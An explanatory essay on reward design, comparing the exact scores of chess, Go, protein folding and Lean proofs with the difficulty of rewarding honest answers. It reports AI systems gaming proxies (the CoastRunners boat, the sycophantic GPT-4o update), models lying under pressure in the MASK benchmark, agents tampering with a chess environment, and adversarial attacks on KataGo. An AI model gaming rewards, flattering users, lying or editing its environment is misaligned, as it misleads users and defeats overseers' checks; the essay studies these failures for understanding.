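# Why chess, Go, protein folding and formal mathematics gave AI exact targets, and whether honest question-answering can have one

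## What it means to aim an optimizer, and what an honest answer is

Artificial intelligence first overtook people at a few tasks where a machine can score an attempt easily and correctly. Programs beat the human champions at chess and Go. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins to within about the width of an atom, and other programs write mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, contain a great deal of knowledge, but nobody has made them reliably truthful by scoring their answers in this way. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether anyone can build the kind of target for honest answers that the rules of chess already provide for the game.

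### Search plus a score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The person who designed the cap is an optimizer, and so is the learning algorithm that trains a neural network, because it searches possible settings of the network's internal numbers for ones that score better.

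In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposes a way to measure how strongly such a process optimizes. If all N possible outcomes are ranked and k of them are at least as good as the one the process reached, it exerted log₂(N/k) bits of optimization, so 20 bits is enough to hit a one-in-a-million target. A very simple optimizer, best-of-n sampling, asks a model for n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 1,024 answers, that comes to about ten bits. Yudkowsky concedes in the follow-up essay *Measuring Optimization Power* that nobody can calculate the figure for most real problems. But the formula takes the ranking as an input, and aiming an optimizer means choosing that ranking. With a bad ranking, 20 bits of search still reach a one-in-a-million outcome, but the wrong one.

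The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that points would reflect the real goal, finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats, and never finished the race, but the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

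### The gap between the score and the aim

The program in the boat was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a system's higher-scoring attempts more likely. A Go program does this when it plays itself and then favours the moves that won. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for a language model. The developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely.

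The rating can draw on ground truth, a check, a simulator or a proxy. Ground truth is the correct answer or outcome we score an attempt against, such as a protein's structure as measured in a laboratory. A check, or verifier, is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt, such as marking an arithmetic test against an answer key. A simulator is a program that computes what follows from an action, as a chess program computes the next position from a move, so that the machine can practise without acting in the real world. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what we want, as points in CoastRunners were for racing well.

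Proxies fail in commercial products as well. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using training that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Its tests before launch had mostly looked good, as had a trial with a small group of users.

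A model's score can rise while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works this out for a check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, where the reward is the share of the model's answers that the check accepts. Suppose that share rises from 60 to 80 percent during training, while the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 40 percent. The reward has increased, but correct answers have fallen from 54 to 48 percent of the total. The paper also proves that even a complete training record cannot reveal the problem, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting it requires auditing a sample of the answers against ground truth.

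Where an exact check exists, researchers can measure how scores from a flawed check diverge from the correct ones as a model is optimized against it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) starts from written rules that a program can apply without error, degrades the check in seven ways, and trains a small language model against each degraded version while the exact check also scores every attempt. A check that lacked just one rule gave the wrong decision in about 10 percent of 124,416 situations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had earlier used the same design with a "gold" scoring model as the ground truth, and measured overoptimization as the gap between the gold score and the score from the proxy, the model being optimized against. More data narrows that gap slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best gold score that optimization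 could reach followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40 percent.

Even if a score measures exactly what developers want, the system they train with it may pursue something else. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program rewarded for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. In those mazes, "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, so in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the program may head for the furniture.

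### Three checklists and one merged list

Several researchers have listed what makes a problem suitable for this approach. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, asks for a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function, and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024). In a combinatorial space, choices multiply; Go has around 10^170 possible positions. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, Hassabis adds that the objective might be a game's score or, in a natural system, the free energy that the system minimizes. A simulator can generate extra data, and ideally one has both a simulator and existing data.

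The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay of 2025, starts from the observation that some solutions are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku is the obvious case. An essay can be the reverse, since checking every statement in it may take longer than writing it did. Wei lists five properties that make a task trainable:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is (objective truth);
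- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks the quality of the solution closely (low noise);
- it is easy to rank solutions as better and worse, as well as right or wrong.

He also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, checking any new attempt is quick.

In *Verifiability*, a blog post of the same year, Andrej Karpathy asks whether an AI can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable (a new attempt can always start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can reward any attempt). Wei and Karpathy both also argue that checkability largely determines what AI masters, which is a bigger claim than their lists of conditions make.

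The lists overlap heavily. Question-answering already meets one condition, a huge search space, because a paragraph of English can take astronomically many forms. The other conditions reduce to five requirements.

| Requirement | Hassabis | Wei | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth: a right answer exists and people agree on it | implied by a clear objective | objective truth | assumed |
| A faithful check: the score follows the ground truth | clear objective | low noise | rewardable, in part |
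| Cheap repetition: attempts and checks cost little | efficient simulator | fast, scalable | resettable, efficient |
| A graded score: near misses beat wild ones | an objective to maximize or minimize | rankable | not listed |
| Material to learn from: data or a simulator | data or simulator | not listed | an environment for practice |

The requirements are not equally strict. Wei notes that most benchmarks mark each answer only right or wrong, but that averaging over many answers gives a usable graded score. The requirement that the check be faithful deserves more care than any of the lists gives it. CoastRunners was resettable, efficient and rewardable, yet the boat circled a lagoon collecting points, on fire, instead of finishing the race. Even "low noise" can mislead if it means that score and quality go together on typical attempts. They probably did for people playing the game in the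 ordinary way, but a strong search also reaches attempts that are not typical. Random errors in a check tend to average out over many trials, while a consistent flaw like the lagoon remains in every trial.

### Truthful and honest

Question-answering could aim for either truthfulness or honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states matches the world, and honest if what it states matches its own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives examples in which the two differ. In one, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, which he believes but which is false. In another, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta thinks his comrade Gris is hiding with his cousins. To mislead his interrogators, he tells them to try the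 cemetery, but Gris happens to be there. A check that compares statements with the world would reject George's honest answer and accept Ibbieta's dishonest one.

(Philosophers' usage can confuse here. In the Encyclopedia's entry a "truthful" statement is one the speaker believes, which is what Evans and colleagues call honest.)

Neither "truthful" nor "honest" covers everything one might want from an answer. When Mary is asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. Her reply is true and she believes it, but it misleadingly suggests that she hasn't seen him, when she had a date with him last night. Evans and colleagues include avoiding such misdirection in "broad truthfulness", which they set aside as too vague for a precise standard. They also note that a system that never states anything is trivially both truthful and honest,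 so any workable target has to reward being informative as well.

They prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, chiefly because honesty is hard to check. Checking it requires access to a system's beliefs, but it is unclear what counts as a belief in an AI system, and a developer could evade the check by building a system that nobody can interpret. Rewarding honesty also leaves a loophole. If training rewards a false statement as well, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement.

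*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty from a model's outputs, at least for simple facts. The researchers asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also gave it a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that the truth would undermine, and counted any statement that contradicted the belief as a lie. They scored whether the belief was correct separately, as accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were markedly more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27 percent, though all the models tested date from early 2025 or before. The method has some error because another language model extracts the answers, and the automatic verdicts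 agreed with hand labels 86 percent of the time. But the difference between the two correlations is too big for that error to explain, which means that a model can improve on tests of fact without becoming more honest.

### Four questions

How much of this matters depends on what someone asks. Four questions, all of them ordinary, run into different trouble.

Ren and colleagues used the example question "What was the US poverty rate in 2020?" The answer, officially 11.4 percent, is a recorded fact. Anyone with the published figure can check a reply in a second, and a program can check a million replies.

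The question *Will the US poverty rate for 2030 be lower than the rate for 2020?* has no ground truth to mark an answer against until the government publishes the 2030 figure. Even then, if a forecaster honestly gave a 70 percent chance and the event did not happen, that one miss would not show that the 70 percent was wrong.

*A study concludes that eating only bison and broccoli improves people's health, and other researchers dispute it. Does the conclusion hold?* The diet is Wei's example of a claim that is quick to state but takes years to verify. The study and the dispute, which are added here, make it even harder to check, because the experts who would have to write the answer key disagree about the answer.

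When a user asks a model "Did you check that citation or guess?", an answer key compiled in advance is no help, because the question is about the model's own conduct. If the model works with a search tool, a log will show whether it opened the source, but not whether it used what it found there or had already settled on the citation and would have given it regardless. Marking the citation right or wrong does not settle the question either, since a lucky guess passes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured a version of this problem and found that a check of only the final decision did no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation of that decision above an unfaithful one. Truthfulness and honesty are unusually close here, because the fact at issue is what the speaker did. An answer can still be honest but false, since a model with a poor grasp of its own workings might sincerely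 report a check that never took place.

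## Chess and Go: the rules score every game

The rules of chess determine which position follows from each move, so a computer program can play a whole game without a board or a human opponent. They also determine who has won when the game is over. This way of scoring a game cannot be wrong, because winning at chess just means reaching a position that the rules count as a win.

### An exact result and a rough estimate

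The result comes only at the end of the game, but a player has to choose moves long before that. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon explained that every position has, in principle, an exact value: +1 if White can force a win, 0 if each side can force at least a draw, and −1 if Black can force a win. A machine could find this value by following every continuation to its end and working backward. But Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 continuations from the opening position, so a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

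A few games have a shortcut. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) have two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find such a formula for chess, and offered an approximate one for a position P:

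f(P) = 200 × kings + 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops + knights) + pawns − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × legal moves + …

Each item on the right-hand side is White's number minus Black's. The king has a weight of 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Weak pawns are doubled, backward or isolated, and a pawn with two of these faults counts twice. The dots stand for further terms that Shannon left out. If White is a knight ahead but has two more doubled pawns than Black and five fewer legal moves, the formula gives 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so White is somewhat better off.

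The exact value is always right, but it can only be a win, draw or loss, and it can't feasibly be computed for most positions. The estimate can be computed immediately and distinguishes a large advantage from a small one, but it is a proxy that fails in predictable ways. For example, when White's queen captures Black's, the formula scores White as a queen ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed looking ahead until the exchanges are over and only then applying the formula, assuming that Black always picks the reply that is worst for White.

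Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a much-refined version of this scheme. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how such programs work, using the later champion Stockfish as its example. Human experts pick out features of a position, such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature gets a weight, set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation is the weighted sum. A fast search then applies this evaluation to tens of millions of positions a second. Better tuning improved the proxy, but people still had to come up with the features.

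In Go, two players place stones on a grid, capture groups by surrounding them, and compete to control the larger area. The rules are simple, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found rules of thumb that evaluated Go positions well. Hassabis and his team's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had to learn to evaluate positions, at first from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, and AlphaZero applied the same method also to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

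### AlphaZero step by step

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and almost nothing else. The program used the rules to work out the position after each move, detect the end of a game, and score it.

Its central component is a neural network, written (**p**, v) = f_θ(s). The network takes a position s and produces **p**, a list giving the probability of each move, and v, a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end. θ stands for the network's adjustable internal numbers, which start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

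AlphaZero chooses each move with a tree search, which in training consisted of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play forward from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability in **p**, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, or the rules score it if the game is over. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second list of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because it draws on what the search found further ahead. The program picks its move at random in proportion to **π**, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends with an outcome z of +1, 0 or −1.

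Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs were from what they should have been:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the forecast with the result. If the network gave v = 0.6 and the player won, the term is 0.16; if the player lost, it is 2.56. The second term multiplies each move's probability in **π** by the logarithm of its probability in **p** and sums the products. With the minus sign in front, it is smallest when **p** matches **π**, so the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find. The last term does not depend on the game. It multiplies ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of the network's internal numbers, by a constant c that sets how much the term counts, and it keeps those numbers from growing too large.

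Only the game result z comes from outside the program, since the program's own search produces **π**. In effect, v is Shannon's f(P) fitted to the results of millions of games, whereas Shannon had to guess the coefficients. Silver and colleagues departed slightly from the rules by cutting off chess and shogi games that ran too long and counting them as draws.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours, and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. In its first match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that people criticized the playing conditions and that AlphaZero may have had better hardware. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a longer match of 1,000 games, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It also won matches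 against a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening library, so the criticism of the first match does not change the conclusion that AlphaZero was stronger. It beat the champion shogi program Elmo in 91.2 percent of games and the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 61 percent.

### An opponent that keeps pace

Forty-four million games in nine hours is more than 1,300 games a second, each with a correct score. No archive of human chess could supply that, and an archive would also contain human mistakes. AlphaGo Zero played roughly five million games against itself, and within 24 hours it beat a program trained on human play, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

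Self-play also solves a problem that a large archive would not. A beginner who only ever faces a champion loses every game, whatever moves it tries, so the results hardly distinguish good moves from bad ones. Against a copy of itself, a program wins about as often as it loses, and a slightly better idea shows up as extra wins. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the result as a loop: the network improves, the games it plays become better, and the better games train a stronger network. (Debate, a proposed training game in which two AIs argue opposite answers before a weaker judge, borrows this arrangement.)

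### A reward that is the goal

AlphaZero is rewarded for winning, which is what its developers wanted, whereas points in CoastRunners were only a stand-in for racing well. Overoptimization can happen only when the score and the goal differ. For AlphaZero they are the same, so more training or a better search may fail to bring further wins, but it cannot make the score diverge from the goal.

If DeepMind had instead rewarded the program for its score on Shannon's formula after 40 moves, a strong optimizer would have learned to hoard pieces, even when giving one up would win the game. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero seems to put less value on material than conventional programs do, and sacrifices pieces early for a much later advantage. It needed only the results of its games to learn when a sacrifice is sound.

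AlphaZero still contains a proxy, because during a game its search relies on v, an estimate of the result that is sometimes wrong. How much those errors matter depends on the search method. Conventional chess programs look for the best move against the best reply, which tends to carry the largest evaluation error up to the final decision. If the evaluation mistakenly rates one position in a million as excellent, the program will tend to play towards it. AlphaZero instead averages over the positions in each branch, so the errors partly cancel. Silver and colleagues suggest this may be why it can combine a neural network with deep search. Looking further ahead also helps, because some lines reach the end of the game, where the rules replace the estimate with the true result.

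All this assumes that the program can affect the result only by playing. This is true of AlphaZero because the software sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and the program has no access to the scoreboard. Language-model agents, however, have sometimes tampered with a chess environment instead of playing the game, and an exact rule for who has won does not protect against a player who can edit the board.

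### Beating a superhuman Go program

If self-play on an exact score led to perfect play, nobody could exploit the resulting programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by AlphaZero-style self-play and was far better than any human professional.

The researchers trained an attacker with much the same method used to train KataGo, but had it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. During its search, the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new program loses nearly every game against full-strength KataGo, so they started the attacker against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

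The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It scattered a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would have won. Under the computer rules used in these games, the stones stay on the board and the territory around them doesn't count for KataGo. The attack works only under those rules, so its success depends partly on their exact wording, but KataGo had trained on the same rules.

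Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

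Human amateurs can beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Both programs are superhuman, and these wins show that they share the flaw.

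### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it again won 47 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, they used a version of KataGo that had trained on the defence for longer. The second put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the attacker. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's convolutional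 network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches, judges the safety of a group by a local method that fails on large groups. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | KataGo needlessly gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
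| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on those two attacks as well (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker that won 81 percent of its games at 512 positions per move won only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing power. But attackers trained with a fraction of the defender's computing power kept finding new versions of the ring, with differences that would matter little to a human player. The transformer also lost, so the convolutional network cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that meets only opponents that play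 as it does may never create the positions that would expose its mistake. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding attacks with less computing power, since the attacks in their nine-round experiment took 18 times as much as the defence.

Each time KataGo lost its ring of stones, the rules correctly scored the game as a loss, and training on those games taught it to avoid that version of the trap. The error was in v, the learned estimate, which was wrong about positions that self-play had almost never produced. An exact reward corrects a program only in the positions it reaches in training, so it does not guarantee correct play elsewhere.

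### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery in *Impartial Games* (2022, revised 2026). A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering the game towards situations it knows. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. Self-play is meant to produce champions. KataGo is not even a champion by this strict definition, because the attackers beat it from the normal starting position.

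Chess programs have similar gaps. Zhou and Riis describe a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves. It comes from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's network favoured a different move, and its search did not find the mate after examining more than a million positions. A conventional search would find it almost instantly.

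Zhou and Riis mainly tested Nim, where Shannon's column-counting rule gives the exact value of every position. They trained an AlphaZero-style program on it and found that learning broke down as the number of piles grew. Part of the reason is that z records exactly who won the game but is an unreliable guide to who was winning halfway through, because either player may have blundered since. This matters less in chess, because a partial view of the board still gives a fair idea of who is ahead, and the network can improve from that rough guess. In Nim, hiding a single pile removes all information about who is winning, so the network has no rough guess to start from, and even a modest share of misleading results can leave it no better than chance. The program coped with fewer than ten piles, whereas Zhou and Riis would have expected an AlphaZero-style method to manage more than fifty. Shannon's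 rule works for any number of piles, and a machine that played Nim perfectly already existed when he described the rule in 1950.

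## Protein folding and formal mathematics: measured structures and checked proofs

A chess program can work out the result of any move from the rules, but biologists have no comparable rules for proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Predicting that shape from the amino acid sequence was an open problem for about fifty years. Hassabis estimates that a typical protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, though a real one folds within milliseconds.

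### Ground truth from the laboratory

In principle, physics can score a protein's possible shapes by their free energy, a quantity that physical systems tend to reduce until they reach equilibrium. The chemist Christian Anfinsen hypothesized that a protein takes the shape with the lowest free energy, so a program could search for that shape much as a chess program searches for a win. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, give three reasons this approach struggled even with medium-sized proteins: simulating the molecules takes too much computing power, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and the models of the physics are not accurate enough. Faster computers would not fix the last problem, because a stronger search would still be looking for the lowest point of a wrong formula. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of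 the program, uses an energy formula as a finishing step to remove physically impossible details, but Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the predictions more accurate.

The ground truth came from experiments instead. Determining a single structure takes months to years of laboratory work, and biologists collect the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind built AlphaFold 2. AlphaZero played that many games of chess against itself about every two minutes. Hassabis describes the archive as "just about enough data" (Hassabis and Manyika).

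Cheaper sequence data supplemented the measured structures. Biologists have sequenced billions of proteins without measuring their shapes, and related sequences from different species contain clues to those shapes. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. AlphaFold 2 takes a table of related sequences as part of its input, and its accuracy drops substantially when the table has fewer than about 30 sequences.

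The developers also made extra training examples from the program's own predictions. They had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences whose shapes nobody had measured, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch, with 75 percent of its examples drawn from these predictions and the rest from the Protein Data Bank. Accuracy improved considerably. The method depends on the first network's confidence being a reliable guide to its accuracy, since confident mistakes would also have gone into the training data.

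### Scoring a predicted shape

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organizers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have recently determined but not yet published. Competitors see only the sequences, so they cannot fit their methods to the answers.

CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. An assessor lays the predicted chain over the measured one and counts how many amino acids end up close to their measured positions, using one particular carbon atom to mark each amino acid's place. The usual version averages four percentages:

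GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the largest percentage of amino acids that any single overlay puts within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions. The other terms are defined the same way for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 60 percent of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 80 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 82.5.

GDT can unduly penalize predictions for a protein made of two rigid parts joined by a flexible link. A prediction might get both parts right but the angle between them wrong, so no overlay fits the whole chain. The local distance difference test, lDDT, doesn't use an overlay. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes the calculation, which starts from the pairs of atoms that lie near each other in the measured structure. It finds the fraction of those distances that the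 prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averages the four fractions. Suppose two atoms are 10 ångströms apart in the measured structure and 11.5 in the prediction. The error of 1.5 ångströms is within only the 2 and 4 ångström thresholds, so this pair contributes one half.

Both scores give credit for near misses, as does the main score AlphaFold 2 trained on. Computing that score means lining up the predicted and measured structures at one amino acid, measuring how far the atoms are from their true positions, and repeating this for every other amino acid. Each protein therefore provides many measurements of where the prediction is wrong and by how much, whereas a game of Go provides one result.

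At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of about 92. Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. This error measure ignores the worst-fitting 5 percent of each chain, some of which may be errors in the experiment. The organizers declared the problem solved. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains whose structures were published after the training data ended and that had no close relative in that data.

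### An error estimate that training could correct

AlphaFold 2 outputs a predicted structure, along with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The score, pLDDT, predicts the lDDT that the amino acid would get if the structure were compared with an experimentally measured one. A small extra network computes it from AlphaFold's internal activations. In training, the measured structure is available, so the program can calculate the true lDDT and correct the estimate.

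This is a self-report, and developers could train it without settling what AlphaFold "believes". Evans and colleagues had objected that checking a system's honesty requires access to its beliefs. pLDDT gets around the objection because it is a claim about AlphaFold's error, which anyone with the measured structure can compute. (Calibration rewards for language models apply the same idea to answers that a program can mark.)

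The estimates are accurate on average. Across 10,795 chains that AlphaFold had not trained on, Jumper and colleagues fitted the line

true lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with a pLDDT of 80 score about 78.6 on average. Single amino acids vary more. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, found a correlation of 0.73 between estimate and truth over 2.8 million amino acids, which means that pLDDT accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy. They treat a score above 70 as a sign that the backbone is generally right, and a score above 90 as a sign that the side chains, the parts that stick out from the backbone, are usually right too. When they ran AlphaFold on nearly every human protein, 58 percent of all the amino acids scored above 70. Decades of experiments had covered 17 percent.

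### Proteins without a single shape

Many stretches of protein have no fixed shape, at least until they bind to something. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that 37 to 50 percent of the amino acids in human proteins are in such disordered regions. AlphaFold still gives coordinates for every atom there. Long regions with a pLDDT below 50 look like loose ribbons, and the researchers warn users not to interpret them as structures.

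A low pLDDT helps identify disordered regions. On a standard test of disorder prediction, a randomly chosen disordered amino acid had a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90 percent of the time, which made pLDDT competitive with the best specialized program. But a low score can also mean that the region takes a definite shape only when attached to another protein, or that AlphaFold failed to find a definite shape that exists. So a user who sees a pLDDT of 40 can't tell from the score whether the region has a definite shape.

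The laboratory data have a related limit. A Protein Data Bank entry usually records a protein in one state under one set of conditions, and Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in such an entry. That structure is a very good but imperfect proxy for the protein's shape in a living cell. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues looked at long proteins for which AlphaFold had been much too confident, and the worst prediction appeared to be a plausible alternative shape of the same protein. That prediction counts as wrong when compared with the one recorded structure, even though the protein may adopt that shape.

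### Lean and its kernel

Checking a mathematical proof requires no laboratory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The system mathematicians use most for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

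In Lean, a proof is an object that the computer can inspect, and a proof of "if A, then B" works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose the library already contains a proof, h, that the square of any even number is even, and someone supplies a proof, k, that 6 is even. Applying h to 6 and k gives a proof that 36 is even. Before accepting this step, Lean checks that k proves exactly what h requires. If k were a proof that 6 is positive, Lean would reject the step, even if the conclusion seemed plausible. A long proof consists of many such steps.

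Lean checks proofs with a fairly small program called the kernel. Much larger programs help people write proofs by filling in routine steps or searching for useful theorems. Those programs may contain bugs, but the bugs don't affect correctness because the kernel checks every finished proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the rest of the system as untrusted by design. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it comes from a professor, a language model or a program that tries steps at random.

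A Go program uses its estimate of the position to choose a move, and KataGo lost games because its estimate was wrong. A program searching for a proof with an equally bad estimate will waste time on hopeless approaches and may find no proof, but any theorem the kernel accepts still follows from the axioms.

### Bugs in the checker

That guarantee assumes that the kernel has no errors. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of a bug. An independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted it.

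In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the episode to argue against Lean's practice of storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. He knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that the first had missed. Two days later de Moura explained that the disproof had passed an outdated version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. He also reported that an AI system from OpenAI had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That answers Paulson's point fairly well, although these later bugs were found by deliberately searching for them, not in a proof that anyone had relied on.

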